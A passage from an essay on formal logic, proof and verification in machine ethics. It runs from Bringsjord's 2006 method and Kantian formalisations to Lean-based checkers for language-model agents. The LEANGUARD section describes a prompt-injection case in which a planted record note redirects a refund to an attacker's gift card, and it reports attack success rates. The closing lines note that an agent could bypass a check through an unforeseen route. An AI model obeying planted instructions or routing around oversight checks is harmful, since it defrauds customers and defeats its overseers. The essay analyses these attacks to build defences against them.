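The 2006 method has the same structure on a smaller scale. Its general truths and facts about the ward make up the world model, its ethical code is the specification, and its theorem prover is the verifier. The newer framework differs mainly in allowing probabilities. Its verifier might prove that the chance of an unacceptable effect is below some bound, rather than that an action is permitted. This would let a hospital distinguish a drug that kills one patient in a million from one that kills one in three, which Horty's logic cannot do.

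Dalrymple and colleagues also recognise degrees of assurance for each part. These range from relying on tests, with no explicit world model, to having a world model that people can show to be sound. A developer could therefore make progress without achieving a complete guarantee.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes a stronger version of Fetzer's objection. People design computer chips to match a simple model, so the gap between model and machine is small, but nobody designed human bodies or societies that way. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require a model of what it does inside a person, and biologists have nothing close to that. Dickson argues that for the most worrying threats the necessary models are too complex to build, and that even if they existed, people could not measure the starting conditions precisely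 enough to use them.

Defenders can answer that a world model can be incomplete if it is deliberately pessimistic. A laboratory that cannot prove a DNA sequence harmless can still limit its machine to a list of sequences known to be safe, and can prove that the machine keeps to the list. This is a sensible safeguard, but it gives up much of what people want from a powerful AI system, which is the ability to do new things. Bringsjord and colleagues made the same trade-off when they restricted their method to settings for which people can write an ethical code.

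Smith identified the underlying difficulty in 1985. In a passage that Ladkin quotes, he says there is not yet a theory of how models relate to the real world. Scientists have methods for testing particular models, and a good deal of practical judgement, but no proof that any model is adequate.

Progress on the three parts has been uneven. By 2026, learned systems had become much better at finding mathematical proofs, which makes the verifier easier to build. They have helped less with showing that a world model is accurate or that a specification expresses what people want. Nobody has publicly produced a guarantee of this kind for a general-purpose AI system acting in the open world. The case for proofs is therefore much stronger for a drug round than for an AI system with free access to the internet.

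### Using proofs and tests together

Step 2 of the trust argument presents testing and proof as alternatives, but people who build verified systems use both. When Paulson asked Klein what his team still tests in seL4, Klein listed the code whose correctness the proof assumes, unverified versions of the kernel, speed and timing, and how the kernel works with other software. The team also tests verified code to confirm that it does what people intended. Paulson concludes that Fetzer's argument succeeds only against someone who thinks verification lets people stop testing altogether.

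The boundary between proof and testing is not sharp. If a decision depends on only a few yes-or-no facts, testers can run the software on every combination. Passing every test then amounts to a proof by cases, provided that the software always gives the same answer to the same combination. Some other grounds for trust fit neither method well. De Millo and colleagues note that engineers learn from one another's failures and build in a margin for error, rather than deducing that a bridge will stand, and that they never take "reliable" to mean "perfect". A hospital can likewise limit how much morphine the robot carries, so that no single mistake can kill a patient.

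Proofs can also help testers decide where to look, because every proof has explicit premises. Fonseca and colleagues applied this in a tool that focuses on the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. Without a proof, testers would have had to search the whole system.

This suggests that the ward robot's overseers should use proofs for rules that must hold in every case, such as that no robot ends life support without authorisation. They should use trials for anything that depends on the physical world or on people, such as whether the sensor reads wristbands correctly in dim light, whether the syringe delivers the right amount, and what nurses do when the robot refuses to act. Trials on the ward would also give the nurses the repeated experience that Alaieri and Vellino think trust requires, and could show them that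 a rule everyone approved on paper is not what they wanted.

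## The argument that ethics is already reasoning from stated principles

An ethical code must be written down before anyone can show, by proof or by trial, that a robot follows it. Bringsjord and colleagues thought ethics was well suited to being written down, because ethicists already state principles and draw conclusions from them. Other researchers have since argued that logic can also help people justify the code they choose. A proof translated into English might also explain why the robot acted as it did.

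### How ethicists argue

The first argument has four steps:

1. Ethicists from Aristotle to Kant to the present put their theories and dilemmas into statements, and reason from these with formal or informal logic.
2. They never try to reduce moral concepts to something below the level of statements, such as the numbers in a neural network.
3. A machine that has to respect ethics should handle it in the form its experts use.
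4. So the machine should handle ethics as statements, by means of logic.

Bringsjord and colleagues point to any bioethics textbook as evidence. They admit that utilitarians attach numbers to outcomes. But the conclusion that a doctor ought to do something is still a statement, and utilitarians defend it by argument like everyone else.

The first step is largely true, but it is true of every academic subject. Physiologists also publish statements about how people keep their balance, but nobody concludes from this that a robot should walk by deriving theorems. The argument needs a reason why the machine's own decisions should take this form. A fair one is that people hold a hospital to account for how its robot treats a patient, and to dispute a decision they need to know which rule and which facts it rests on.

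Bringsjord and colleagues place their work in the tradition of Leibniz, who hoped that philosophers would one day resolve their disputes by calculation. Calculation can settle what follows from agreed premises, but ethicists mostly disagree about the premises.

The article also argues from logic's record in computer science, which grew out of logic and still relies on it. That record is a reason to expect good theorem provers, but it is little evidence of whether ethics is suited to them.

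### Rules from the coherence of reasons

Even if a code should consist of statements, people still have to find the right ones. Anderson and Anderson had a program learn them from ethicists' verdicts on cases. In one case, a patient refuses to take a drug on time, and the system can either notify a supervisor or stay silent. The drug would make the patient more comfortable, but missing it does no harm.

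The program scores each option on avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Notifying gets (0, 1, −2) and staying silent gets (0, −1, 2). According to the Andersons, the experts' verdict is that the system should stay silent. Given enough such verdicts, the program infers a general principle for when to challenge a patient's decision.

Hooker and Kim object to this foundation in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018). They point out that people's moral intuitions shift with irrelevant details of a situation, and they see no sign that professional ethicists' intuitions are steadier. The program also has nothing to learn from when the experts disagree. The Andersons would keep machines out of such cases, but Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may end up in one anyway, and that doing nothing is also a choice.

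They try to derive rules from what it takes for an agent's reasons to be coherent:

1. An action, unlike a reflex, has reasons. It follows an "action plan" of the form "if these reasons apply, do this".
2. If certain reasons justify an action for one agent, they justify it for every agent to whom they apply.
3. So anyone who acts on a plan endorses everybody's acting on it.
4. It is therefore incoherent to act on a plan whose reasons would no longer hold if everybody acted on it.

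Suppose a customer sees watches on open display in a shop without guards or cameras, and steals one. She would like a new watch (C₁), and she can get away with stealing one (C₂). Let A stand for the theft, and let ⇒ link a plan's reasons to its action. Hooker and Kim write ◇S for "the agent can rationally believe S" and P(S) for "S is physically possible". Her plan passes only if

◇P(C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x) ⇒ A(x))).

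In words, the customer, a, must be able to believe that she could still steal the watch for these reasons if everyone with the same reasons stole too. She cannot believe that, because the shop would then lock up its watches.

A plan could pass this test by being very specific. Suppose an ambulance driver who is late for an appointment with his boss turns on the siren. If his plan covers only appointments with a boss in heavy traffic, he can believe that sirens would still work even if every driver followed the same plan, because the situation is rare. Hooker and Kim therefore test the most general plan that truly describes the agent's reasoning. If the driver would also use the siren to collect his children on time, his real plan is to use it whenever he is in a hurry, and that plan fails the test.

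The verdict now depends on an honest account of the driver's reasons, and no formula can check whether the account is honest. For machines, Hooker and Kim treat the programmer as the agent and leave it to people to identify the plans.

They add two more principles. A plan must not interfere with other people's coherent plans unless those people have given informed consent. Pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car she has not seen does not violate this principle, because she planned to cross only if no cars were coming. The agent should then choose, among the plans that pass both tests, one that it can rationally believe does the most good.

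These principles reverse the experts' verdict when applied to the patient who refuses the drug. Notifying the supervisor does more good, and it does not interfere with anything the patient plans to do. The patient may prefer that the supervisor not know, but Hooker and Kim say a preference is not an action plan. If notification would take away some of the patient's privileges, the hospital needs informed consent to the policy beforehand.

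Someone who thinks a patient's wish for privacy deserves weight will reject this definition of autonomy for the same reason they reject the verdict. The derivation makes it much easier to find where two people disagree. But Hooker and Kim claim to have removed reliance on moral intuition, and it is hard to see how anyone could choose between rival definitions of autonomy without that intuition.

### Principles and data about opinion

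Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, use the same principles to argue against the idea that machines should learn ethics from what people do or approve of. Their main premise is that no valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. For example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from people on Twitter and was soon answering racist and misogynistic messages with similar ones. It had accurately learned how those people wrote. To choose better people for it to learn from, its makers would have needed a standard that the data could not supply.

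Facts still matter in their scheme, because an ethical principle implies a "test proposition" for each action plan, and observation determines whether it is true. For the theft, the test proposition is the formula above, and researchers could gather evidence about it by asking shop owners how they would react if theft became widespread.

Driving customs show how a machine with fixed principles can take account of what people think without treating popular opinion as the final authority. In some countries, drivers pull into traffic without waiting for a gap, and other drivers expect it and make allowances. Elsewhere the same move could cause an accident. The principle of doing the most good therefore requires different driving in the two places, because other drivers' expectations differ.

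The argument has a cost for the 2006 proposal, though. That a hospital's board has chosen a code is also a fact, and it does not follow that anyone ought to obey the code. Bringsjord and colleagues are willing to mechanise whatever the overseers choose, but Kim and colleagues want principles with a justification in ethical theory. They do not offer one themselves and refer readers to the philosophical literature, where philosophers often test principles against their judgements about cases. Such principles are less independent of opinion than the name "independently justified" suggests. (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's work on Gewirth with LogiKEy at least put the argument for a principle into the formalisation.)

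People can state principles in English, so the case for principles does not by itself justify using formal logic. Kim and colleagues borrow logical notation to make their tests precise, but they do not define a deductive system, so a theorem prover could not run the tests as written.

### Kant's test as a logic

In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) provides rules of inference for a closely related principle. Kant held that people should act only on a maxim that they can at the same time will as a universal law. A maxim has the form "I will do this action for this purpose". Olson, a computer scientist at the University of Iowa, follows an interpretation defended by the philosophers Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard, in which a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose in a world where everyone acted on the maxim.

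In Olson's main example, Karli wants money to travel. She considers promising her friend Jan that she will repay a loan, with no intention of doing so. Her maxim is:

For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli)).

To universalise it, the logic replaces the names with variables. Everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody:

∀x(Wills(x, HasTravelMoney(x)) → ∃y Does(x, falsePromise(y))).

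The logic cannot condemn the maxim without some knowledge of the world, so Olson adds three background facts:

- **B1:** Somebody other than Karli also wills to have travel money.
- **B2:** A promise to repay gets someone the money only if the other person believes it.
- **B3:** People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

The proof also uses rules about willing. Whoever wills something also wills what follows from it, and nobody wills both a thing and its opposite. Acting on a maxim implies that the action brings about the purpose. The reasoning then runs:

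1. Suppose Karli wills the universal law. By B1, somebody makes a false promise.
2. By B3, nobody believes promises to repay.
3. By B2, such promises get nobody any money. So Karli wills a world in which her own promise does not get her the money.
4. Suppose she also wills to act on her maxim in that world. Then she wills that her promise does get her the money.
5. Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible.

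None of the background facts mentions right or wrong, so Olson can fairly say that the verdict does not come from a built-in rule against lying. The logic also accounts for purposes. A surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save the patient's life passes the test, because surgery would still save lives if every surgeon acted this way. A flat rule against causing harm would need an exception for surgery.

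But B3 is far too strong. It implies that a single false promise, anywhere, stops everyone from believing promises. Karli's promise to Jan is itself false, so if she acts on her maxim, then by B3 nobody believes promises, and by B2 her promise cannot get her the money, although her maxim requires that it does. The contradiction follows from her maxim alone, so the proof does not need Kant's universal law. If the background facts also included one false promise by a stranger, the same reasoning would imply that an honest borrower acts wrongly.

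Olson recognises that promising survives occasional breaches, and plans to add expressions such as "few" and "most". If B3 said only that people stop believing promises when most are false, Karli's lie alone would not undermine promising, and the proof would have to appeal to everyone else's lies, as Kant intended. But someone has to notice the problem before fixing it, and checking the proof line by line would not reveal it, because it is in a premise that looks like common sense.

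Olson's test also depends on how people describe an action. A murderer's maxim might pass if it described the killing, accurately, as destroying a collection of cells. The ambulance driver used the same trick, and Olson accepts that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement.

The test permits a maxim if no contradiction follows from willing it. Olson's logic contains first-order logic, so no program can prove the absence of a contradiction in every case where there is none. This is a further difficulty for a robot that acts only on proved permissions.

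### Whether anyone can write the code

Moral particularists think that trying to state moral principles is a mistake, and they deny that morality is best understood through them. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, holds that moral thought "in no way depends on a suitable provision of" principles, in a passage quoted in PhilPapers' *moral particularism*.

Dancy's main argument is that reasons are holistic, meaning that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another, or not matter at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. A remark's humour is usually a reason to make it, but may be no reason at all if the remark would also hurt someone, and may be a stronger reason than usual if the mood is needlessly gloomy. So a principle that gave humour the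 same weight in every case would be wrong.

Defenders of principles reply that the changes may follow a pattern. "Humour counts in favour of a remark unless the remark is offensive" is also a rule, and defeasible logics can express such rules. Dancy answers that if reasons are holistic, any true principle would be a "cosmic accident". That may matter to a philosopher who wants to know what morality is, but a hospital's overseers could be content with a principle that held reliably on their ward, even if it did so by accident.

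The philosopher Richard Holton suggests that moral principles contain a hidden clause. On his view, an action is wrong if it is a lie "and that's it", meaning that no other principle overrides the one against lying in the circumstances. This fits how people talk, but "that's it" would be the hardest premise for a robot to prove, because nobody can list everything that might override a principle, just as nobody can list everything that might stop a car from starting.

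McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, raises a deeper objection. He thinks no adult's moral outlook fits into universal principles, and rejects the view that a kind person knows what to do by deducing it from such a principle and a fact about the situation. However carefully someone writes the principles down, he thinks, there will be cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Bringsjord and colleagues list Aristotle first among ethicists who reason from statements, but McDowell takes from Aristotle the view that the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part.

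McDowell thinks people resist this because they assume that anyone who acts consistently must be following a rule that somebody could state. He answers with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, and then continues with 1004, 1008. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits either continuation. People are right to expect a pupil to continue with 1002, but McDowell says their confidence rests on a shared human sense of what counts as going on in the same way. If even arithmetic depends on that sense, then depending on it openly does not make a moral judgement less rational.

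This argument removes one reason for thinking that ethics must be codifiable, but it does not show that ethics cannot be codified. McDowell supports that stronger claim mostly by appealing to how implausible a complete code looks "to an unprejudiced eye". He also accepts that people can set out the steps of a number series as a deduction. Ball, Helliwell and Rossi (2025) take up his argument in *Can Machines Act Ethically?* and note how strongly it conflicts with the ordinary idea that consistent action follows a general rule.

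Particularists also argue that brilliant philosophers have searched for true moral principles throughout history, yet no principle has won wide agreement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* lists this as one of their chief motives. On the other side, the essay *Virtues and rules* observes that people often reach their best judgements by asking how principles bear on a case, as when someone thinks "I promised to be there, but this is an emergency". This describes moral thinking fairly, but the person still has to judge that the emergency matters more, and a robot's code would have to settle this in advance.

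A more practical reply is that some principles explain why actions are right, while others help people act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to advice about shares. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success is, but "have a diversified portfolio" is more useful to an investor. A ward's code only has to help people act, so it can be a good guide to drug rounds without capturing anyone's whole moral outlook.

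McDowell's objection still applies to a good guide, though. Suppose the patient in bed 4 has a morphine prescription and a clear allergy test. Her son is about to visit and she wants to be alert, but she has not told anyone. A nurse who saw her watching the door might ask whether she would rather wait. The robot has a valid proof that it may give the dose, and nothing in its premises marks the case as unusual.

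The overseers can add a rule that the robot must ask before every dose, and they will probably add many such rules after similar surprises. The method also leaves some room for judgement when the code permits a dose without requiring it. The part of the robot that proposes actions, or a nurse, can then weigh any detail of the case and decide against the dose. There is less room for judgement when the code requires the dose at six o'clock.

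### Proofs as explanations

Proofs in the 2006 method are meant to be put into English. A proof about morphine might read: "The code permits a robot to give a drug that a doctor has prescribed if the patient is not allergic to it. A doctor has prescribed morphine for this patient. Her test shows no allergy. So I may give her morphine." Hooker and Kim claim a similar advantage for their approach, because a machine can explain an action by citing the plan behind it.

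If the English follows the proof faithfully, each sentence corresponds to a premise or a step that the checker accepted. A nurse who knows that the allergy test belongs to another patient can point to the false sentence. This is more useful than an account written afterwards to make a decision sound reasonable.

Long proofs lose much of this advantage. People at a bedside are unlikely to read thousands of lines, even in natural deduction. A summary has to leave something out, perhaps the step that a critic would question. If a language model writes the summary, somebody also has to check that it matches the proof. A permission may also have several proofs, and the robot will cite whichever one its prover found.

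A permission proof also explains only why the robot was allowed to act, not why it chose that action. If a neural network proposed the dose because training had rewarded it for finishing the round early, the English proof would include the prescription and the allergy test, but nothing about the round.

A proof that someone ought to act may give a strange reason for acting. Olson proves that Karli must not adopt the maxim of never helping anyone in order to have time for leisure. Roughly, everyone needs help to stay alive, so if nobody helped anyone, Karli would not be alive to want leisure. The logic defines an action as obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible. It follows that Karli ought to help somebody in order to have time for leisure.

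In one of McDowell's examples, a person misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend, because the friend is in trouble and she can offer comfort. A robot could rightly conclude that it should help, but cite its own leisure or the needs of the hospital's schedule as the reason. Its explanation would be formally correct, but hardly anyone would accept the reason, and the friend would learn nothing worth knowing from it. Overseers therefore have to check the reasons in the proofs as well as the conclusions.

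### Principles in plain English

Machines can now work with natural language, which removes the reason Bringsjord and colleagues gave for translating ethical codes into formulas. AI companies give language models principles in ordinary English, and Anthropic calls its document a constitution.

Kim and colleagues relied on another old doubt about neural networks. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that a purely associative system might be able to represent "Mary loves John" but not "John loves Mary". Kim and colleagues took this as a sign that such systems are badly suited to moral reasoning, which applies the same rule to different people. Today's language models swap the names easily, so this is no longer a good reason to prefer logic.

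Models also have an advantage where codes are weakest, because they can apply a word such as "harm" to cases that nobody listed. McDowell describes pupils who learn to do this from a few examples and some surrounding talk. But he thought people could rely on such pupils because they share a human nature and a way of life with their teachers, which people cannot assume of a model. They have only the model's record so far, and even a perfect record is not enough, since the pupil who wrote 1004 had also made no mistakes up to 1000.

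In SDL, a prover working from consistent premises cannot prove both that the robot must give a dose and that it may withhold that dose. There is no such guarantee that a language model will avoid saying yes to both when asked about them separately, and its answer to either question may also change when someone rewords it. Testers can measure how often both kinds of inconsistency occur, just as they have measured how often agents built on these models break written policies.

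Such tests need a standard of correct reasoning, and deontic logicians do not agree on one. In standard deontic logic, a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it. A model that denied this would be wrong by the rules of that logic, but most English speakers would agree with the model. A low score could therefore reflect a fault in the logic.

The better remaining argument for formalising a code is that overseers have to decide what words like "harm" cover before the robot starts work, and other people can inspect and criticise that decision. Two models given the same page of principles in English may reach different verdicts because they apply different meanings of "harm", and a reader of the page cannot tell which verdict to expect. English is still easier for most people to read, so a hospital might reasonably keep its whole code in English and formalise only the rules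 where a misunderstanding could kill someone.

The makers of the 2006 method advised keeping robots out of life-or-death situations for which experts cannot state principles. The method enforced this advice, because a robot without a code could not prove that it was permitted to do anything. A language model will give a verdict whether or not anyone has stated a principle, so a hospital that wants to follow the advice now has to keep the model out of those situations itself. McDowell's readers may think the advice too weak, since even clear principles will sometimes give the wrong answer. They would want a person to confirm each life-or-death decision, even when the robot has a proof.

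## Combining learned systems with a proof checker

An organisation that formalises only its most important rules can leave the rest of the work to a learned system. The learned system interprets requests and proposes actions, and a separate logic-based program checks whether the rules allow each action. The 2006 method already allowed this division of labour. Language models can now hold a conversation, look up records and operate other software, so they can propose far more actions than the robots of 2006 could. But these models do not follow written policies reliably, which makes a separate check more useful.

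Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built and tested such a check in *LEANGUARD* for agents that act by calling software tools. They wrote the policies in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so the same text can run as a program and be the subject of a proof.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a shop has this written policy, simplified from the retail rules that Sankar and colleagues used: "Customers who have identified themselves may return goods from their own delivered orders. Refunds go to the payment method used for the order. Get the customer's agreement first."

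Somebody has to turn this into a formal policy. Let u be the customer in the conversation, o the order and m the payment method that will receive the money:

a refund of o to m is allowed ↔ identified(u) ∧ owns(u, o) ∧ delivered(o) ∧ paidwith(o, m) ∧ agreed(u, o, m).

A customer asks to return a lamp from order 512, which she paid for by credit card. While looking up the order, the agent reads a note that an attacker has planted in the records, telling it to send refunds to gift card 77. The agent obeys and proposes refunding order 512 to that card.

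The checking program intercepts this call before it reaches the shop's system. It takes the facts from the shop's database and its own record of earlier events, and does not count the agent's claims or the contents of the planted note as evidence. The customer has identified herself, the order is hers, and it has arrived. But she did not pay with gift card 77, and she has not agreed to this refund, so the program refuses the call.

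The refusal includes the rules that failed and a hint in English. The agent changes the payment method to the credit card, and a screen outside its control shows the customer the exact refund. She agrees, the agent proposes the corrected call, and all five conditions now hold. The program records the refund as begun before it sends the call, so if the connection fails, the agent cannot retry and refund her twice.

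LEANGUARD's general rule has the same structure. It allows a call only if at least one permit covers it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and the program can evaluate all of these without an error. For example, if a rule forbids a second refund and the refund record is unreadable, the last condition blocks the call instead of letting it proceed as if there had been no earlier refund.

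Rules can also refer to the past. One operator means that something happened earlier, another that it held at the previous relevant event, and a third that it has held since some event. A policy can use the first to require that the agent read an order before changing it.

LEANGUARD is an extreme case of doing the proofs before the robot starts work. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that evaluates policies and, separately, a mathematical definition of what policies mean. They then proved in Lean that the two agree for every policy and every history of events, so checking a refund only requires running the program. The 2006 method would require a new proof for each call.

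They did use individual proofs in a further experiment, in which a search program looked for the repair itself. The program tries up to 32 changes to a refused call and returns the first version that it can prove the policy allows. In the example, it could replace the gift card with the credit card, but it could not supply the customer's agreement.

### What the tests of LEANGUARD found

Sankar and colleagues used 278 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telephone company. They tested five Qwen language models, all small by current standards, with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each model attempted each task once under each of three conditions, which gave 1,390 conversations per condition.

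| | No check | Refusal only | Refusal with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls carried out | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Conversations in which a judge found a violation | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The 33 forbidden calls occurred in 28 conversations, about 2 per cent of the total. The real number may be higher, because nobody could determine afterwards whether the customers had agreed. No forbidden calls were carried out in the two checked conditions, but this only confirms that the software worked as designed, since a program that carries out only permitted calls cannot carry out a forbidden one. The program stopped 1,702 calls in those two conditions, but many would have done no damage. Nearly a third were invalid, mostly attempts by telephone-company agents to use tools on the customer's own device.

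How much refusals reduce task completion depends on whether they include reasons. When agents received no reasons, completion fell by 3.8 percentage points, which is unlikely to be chance. When they received reasons, it fell by 1.8 points, which could easily be chance. Agents that received reasons also repeated fewer blocked calls, and more often met the missing requirement and then succeeded (48 times, compared with 34 without reasons).

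With reasons, though, retail completion fell by 7.9 points, a larger loss than the average, while completion of the airline and telephone tasks rose slightly. When Sankar and colleagues ran one model four times on each of the benchmark's official test tasks, its retail completion fell by 11.9 points. One possible cause is a rule that lets an agent modify each order only once, which is stricter than the benchmark's own policy. That rule was among those that failed in 158 of the stopped calls.

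They also tested the agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker gives an agent instructions directly or hides them in material it will read. With the check, the success rate fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent for direct attacks and from 22.3 to 3.8 per cent for indirect ones. But the agents had permission only to read data in these tests, so they also failed most harmless tasks that required changing something. Completion of harmless tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. The telephone company is a fairer test, because its harmless tasks rarely required changes. The agents still completed about 75 per cent of them, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent.

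The effort and delay involved are harder to judge. The three customer-service policies took 583 lines of Lean, with 45 rules for 43 tools, and people had to review them by hand. The search for repairs took a median of 2 milliseconds, but Sankar and colleagues ran it afterwards on recorded refusals, not while the agents were working. They do not report how much delay the check itself adds to a call.

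The search found provable repairs for 88 of the 252 refusals in which the call's details were at fault. In 64 of the 88, the repair was to send a refund to the original payment method, as in the example. Most of the other refusals needed something that no change of details could provide, such as the customer's approval.

### A proposal for financial agents

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a similar check for agents that trade on financial markets. Compliance officers write the rules in English, and Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem-proving system, translates them into Lean. When an agent proposes a trade, the software submits to Lean the claim that the trade satisfies the rules. The trade goes ahead only if Lean verifies the claim.

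This proposal relies more than LEANGUARD does on a learned system to write the formal policy, but it has much less evidence behind it. Rashie reports no measurements of the complete system.

| Claim | Support offered |
|---|---|
| A check takes about 5 microseconds | Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for controlling access to software |
| Lean corrects errors in translated policies | Aristotle's record of repairing mathematical proofs |
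| The design satisfies the American rule on market access | An argument from the text of the rule |

The first figure comes from checking whether a user may access something, not from proving that a trade meets a set of financial rules. Lean's kernel only checks proofs, so another program has to find them first. Finding a proof may take very little time when the rule compares two numbers, but we can't infer from Amazon's test how long it would take for rules that combine many conditions.

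The second claim confuses an error in a proof with an error in the formal rule it relies on. One of Rashie's sample rules is "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital." This could limit each trade or the day's total. Under the first reading, an agent could commit 9 per cent in the morning and another 9 per cent in the afternoon. Lean would accept either translation, because both are grammatical and consistent. If the firm meant the daily total but the translation limited each trade, a proof that the afternoon trade complied would be correct, and the trade would still break the firm's rule.

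Rashie calls the translation step the system's main vulnerability. He plans a trial period in which people compare the system's verdicts with those of compliance staff, which would provide the measurement the proposal most needs.

### Learning which reasons take priority

LEANGUARD and the financial proposal can stop an agent from doing something forbidden, but they cannot make it do anything. Bringsjord and colleagues also wanted to ensure that robots perform their obligatory actions, which requires the logical component to do more than block forbidden actions.

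Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a reinforcement learning agent that delivers a package in a small simulated world. The agent has to cross a bridge, where it may meet a person whom it could push into the river. Another person may fall in and need rescuing.

The agent's ethics consist of default rules, in a form Horty developed for reasoning about what one ought to do. Under one rule, if there is a person on the bridge, the agent has a duty not to push anyone in. Under another, if there is a person in the water, the agent has a duty to rescue them. If no action fulfils both duties, the agent follows the rule with the higher priority. If neither has priority, it picks one at random.

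The agent learns these rules from a "moral judge". When the agent does something wrong, the judge names the duty it should have fulfilled and the fact that gave rise to that duty. The agent adds the rule if it is new and ranks it above the rules it had followed. In the experiments the judge was a program that ranked rescuing above not pushing, but Dargasz intends people to take this role. The design partly answers Birnbaum's complaint that logicists had little to say about learning from cases.

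Once the rules have determined the agent's duties, learned networks carry them out. If the agent has a duty to rescue someone, a network trained for rescues takes control. If it only has to avoid pushing people, another network estimates which step would push someone and blocks that step, while the agent continues its delivery.

Somebody fell into the water in 631 of 1,000 test runs, and the agent carried out a rescue in each of those 631. It also pushed someone off the bridge in 44 runs, the same number in which it had detected a conflict between its duties. The pushes were therefore consistent with the ranking it had learned.

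They were also unnecessary. Dargasz compared this agent with one trained by a more common method, which combines delivery, rescue and not pushing into a single score. In 1,000 runs, the second agent made 874 rescues, saving everyone who fell in, and pushed nobody. It had learned to wait one step for the bridge to clear, which still left time for the rescue.

Dargasz replies that the second agent had learned how long people take to drown in that particular simulation, which nobody would know in real life. This is a reasonable objection to judging the ranking by one simulated world. But a fixed ranking also ignores probabilities that people could estimate. In one version of the simulation, a collision pushed the person into the water half the time, and a person in the water had a 30 per cent chance of drowning at each step. The agent faced the conflict at the start of 1,000 runs. It pushed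 someone into the water 450 times and completed only 413 rescues. An agent ought to consider how likely a rescue is to succeed before taking a serious risk to attempt it.

A second test shows more clearly where a guarantee would have to come from. Dargasz trained the agent in a world where a person always stood on the left bridge, then moved that person to the right bridge. The rule against pushing had not changed, yet the agent pushed someone 438 times in 1,000 runs without any conflict of duties. The network meant to block dangerous steps had learned only that the left bridge was dangerous.

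After Dargasz retrained that network, the pushing stopped, but the agent kept trying to use the right bridge and delivered its package in only 586 runs. Retraining the delivery network as well solved the problem. The single-score agent also failed when the person moved, making 195 pushes, and had to be retrained from scratch. Separate components therefore made repairs easier, but correct rules did not ensure correct behaviour, because a learned network determined what counted as following them.

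### What the guarantee covers

LEANGUARD's guarantee is stronger because no learned network evaluates its rules. Sankar and colleagues state that the agent cannot cause a change that the formal policy forbids, provided that the facts given to the check match reality and every consequential call passes through it. The guarantee does not cover whether the formal policy matches the written one.

People can make autoformalisation, in which a learned model translates ordinary language into formal statements, much safer even though they cannot prove it correct. For LEANGUARD, a language model drafted the rules and people corrected them. Sankar and colleagues warn that the proofs would not catch any remaining mistakes, and they give no error rate for the drafts. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, suggest a similar procedure, in which software also checks the drafted rules for contradictions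 and redundancy before experts approve them. These checks would catch a careless draft but miss a consistent misreading, such as the one about daily capital. A shop could also test the formal policy by running it on a few hundred past refunds and investigating every case where its result differed from the staff's decision.

A correct policy can still allow a wrong action if it is applied to false facts. In LEANGUARD's tests, a language model played the part of the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded the wrong agreement, for example by leaving out a limit that the customer had placed on the payment. The check then allowed the call because its records showed an agreement. A real screen with a button would avoid this error, but some important facts cannot be collected that way. Drechsler and Plump give the example of a rule against manipulating people. A program can apply the rule only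 after something has classified a piece of advice as manipulative, and if the classification is wrong, correct reasoning leads to the wrong action.

A cautious check can also block harmless actions. In the medical part of the prompt-injection tests, LEANGUARD blocked agents from registering patients. Registration comes early in those tasks, so blocking it accounted for 992 of the 1,918 harmless tasks that agents completed without the check but failed with it.

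An agent can do harm without making a forbidden call. Sankar and colleagues examined the 289 attacks that succeeded despite the check and found that it had allowed no call that changed anything. The damage was in what the agents wrote, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis. Direct attacks meant to make a medical agent ignore an allergy still succeeded in 26.4 per cent of cases, down from 57.5 per cent. Such an agent might be unable to order the wrong drug but still persuade a nurse to give it.

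An action can also comply with a company's policy and still be unethical, as with the harsh hospital code in the 2006 article. If the shop's policy unfairly denied refunds for faulty goods, the check would enforce it just as strictly. Drechsler and Plump accept that formal properties cannot determine which ethics a society should choose.

Their own program makes that choice visible by ranking ethical properties in a table. Protecting life has priority 100, for example, and truthfulness 50. The program compares possible actions at the highest priority where they differ. If an attacker asks where somebody is, it ranks lying above telling the truth, because the truth would endanger a life. It needs no special exception for such lies, and it still reports that the lie violates truthfulness. If two actions are equal at every level, it reports that the table cannot decide between them. People who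 disagree with a verdict can see which priority produced it, but they still have to argue about whether that priority is right.

### Where to put the check

The guarantee also requires every consequential call to pass through the check, which depends on how engineers build the whole machine. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argued in 2015 that ethical control must be part of a robot's operating system, or it will be dangerously brittle. A robot runs many programs, often from different makers. If safeguards are left to each program, one that lacks them can still move the robot's arm. A layer beneath all the programs that every command must pass through also checks programs whose makers added no safeguards.

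A language-model agent that can write and run its own code might bypass a check on the official refund tool by reaching the payment system through a route its makers did not foresee. The operating system can prevent this by letting the agent access the network only through the check.

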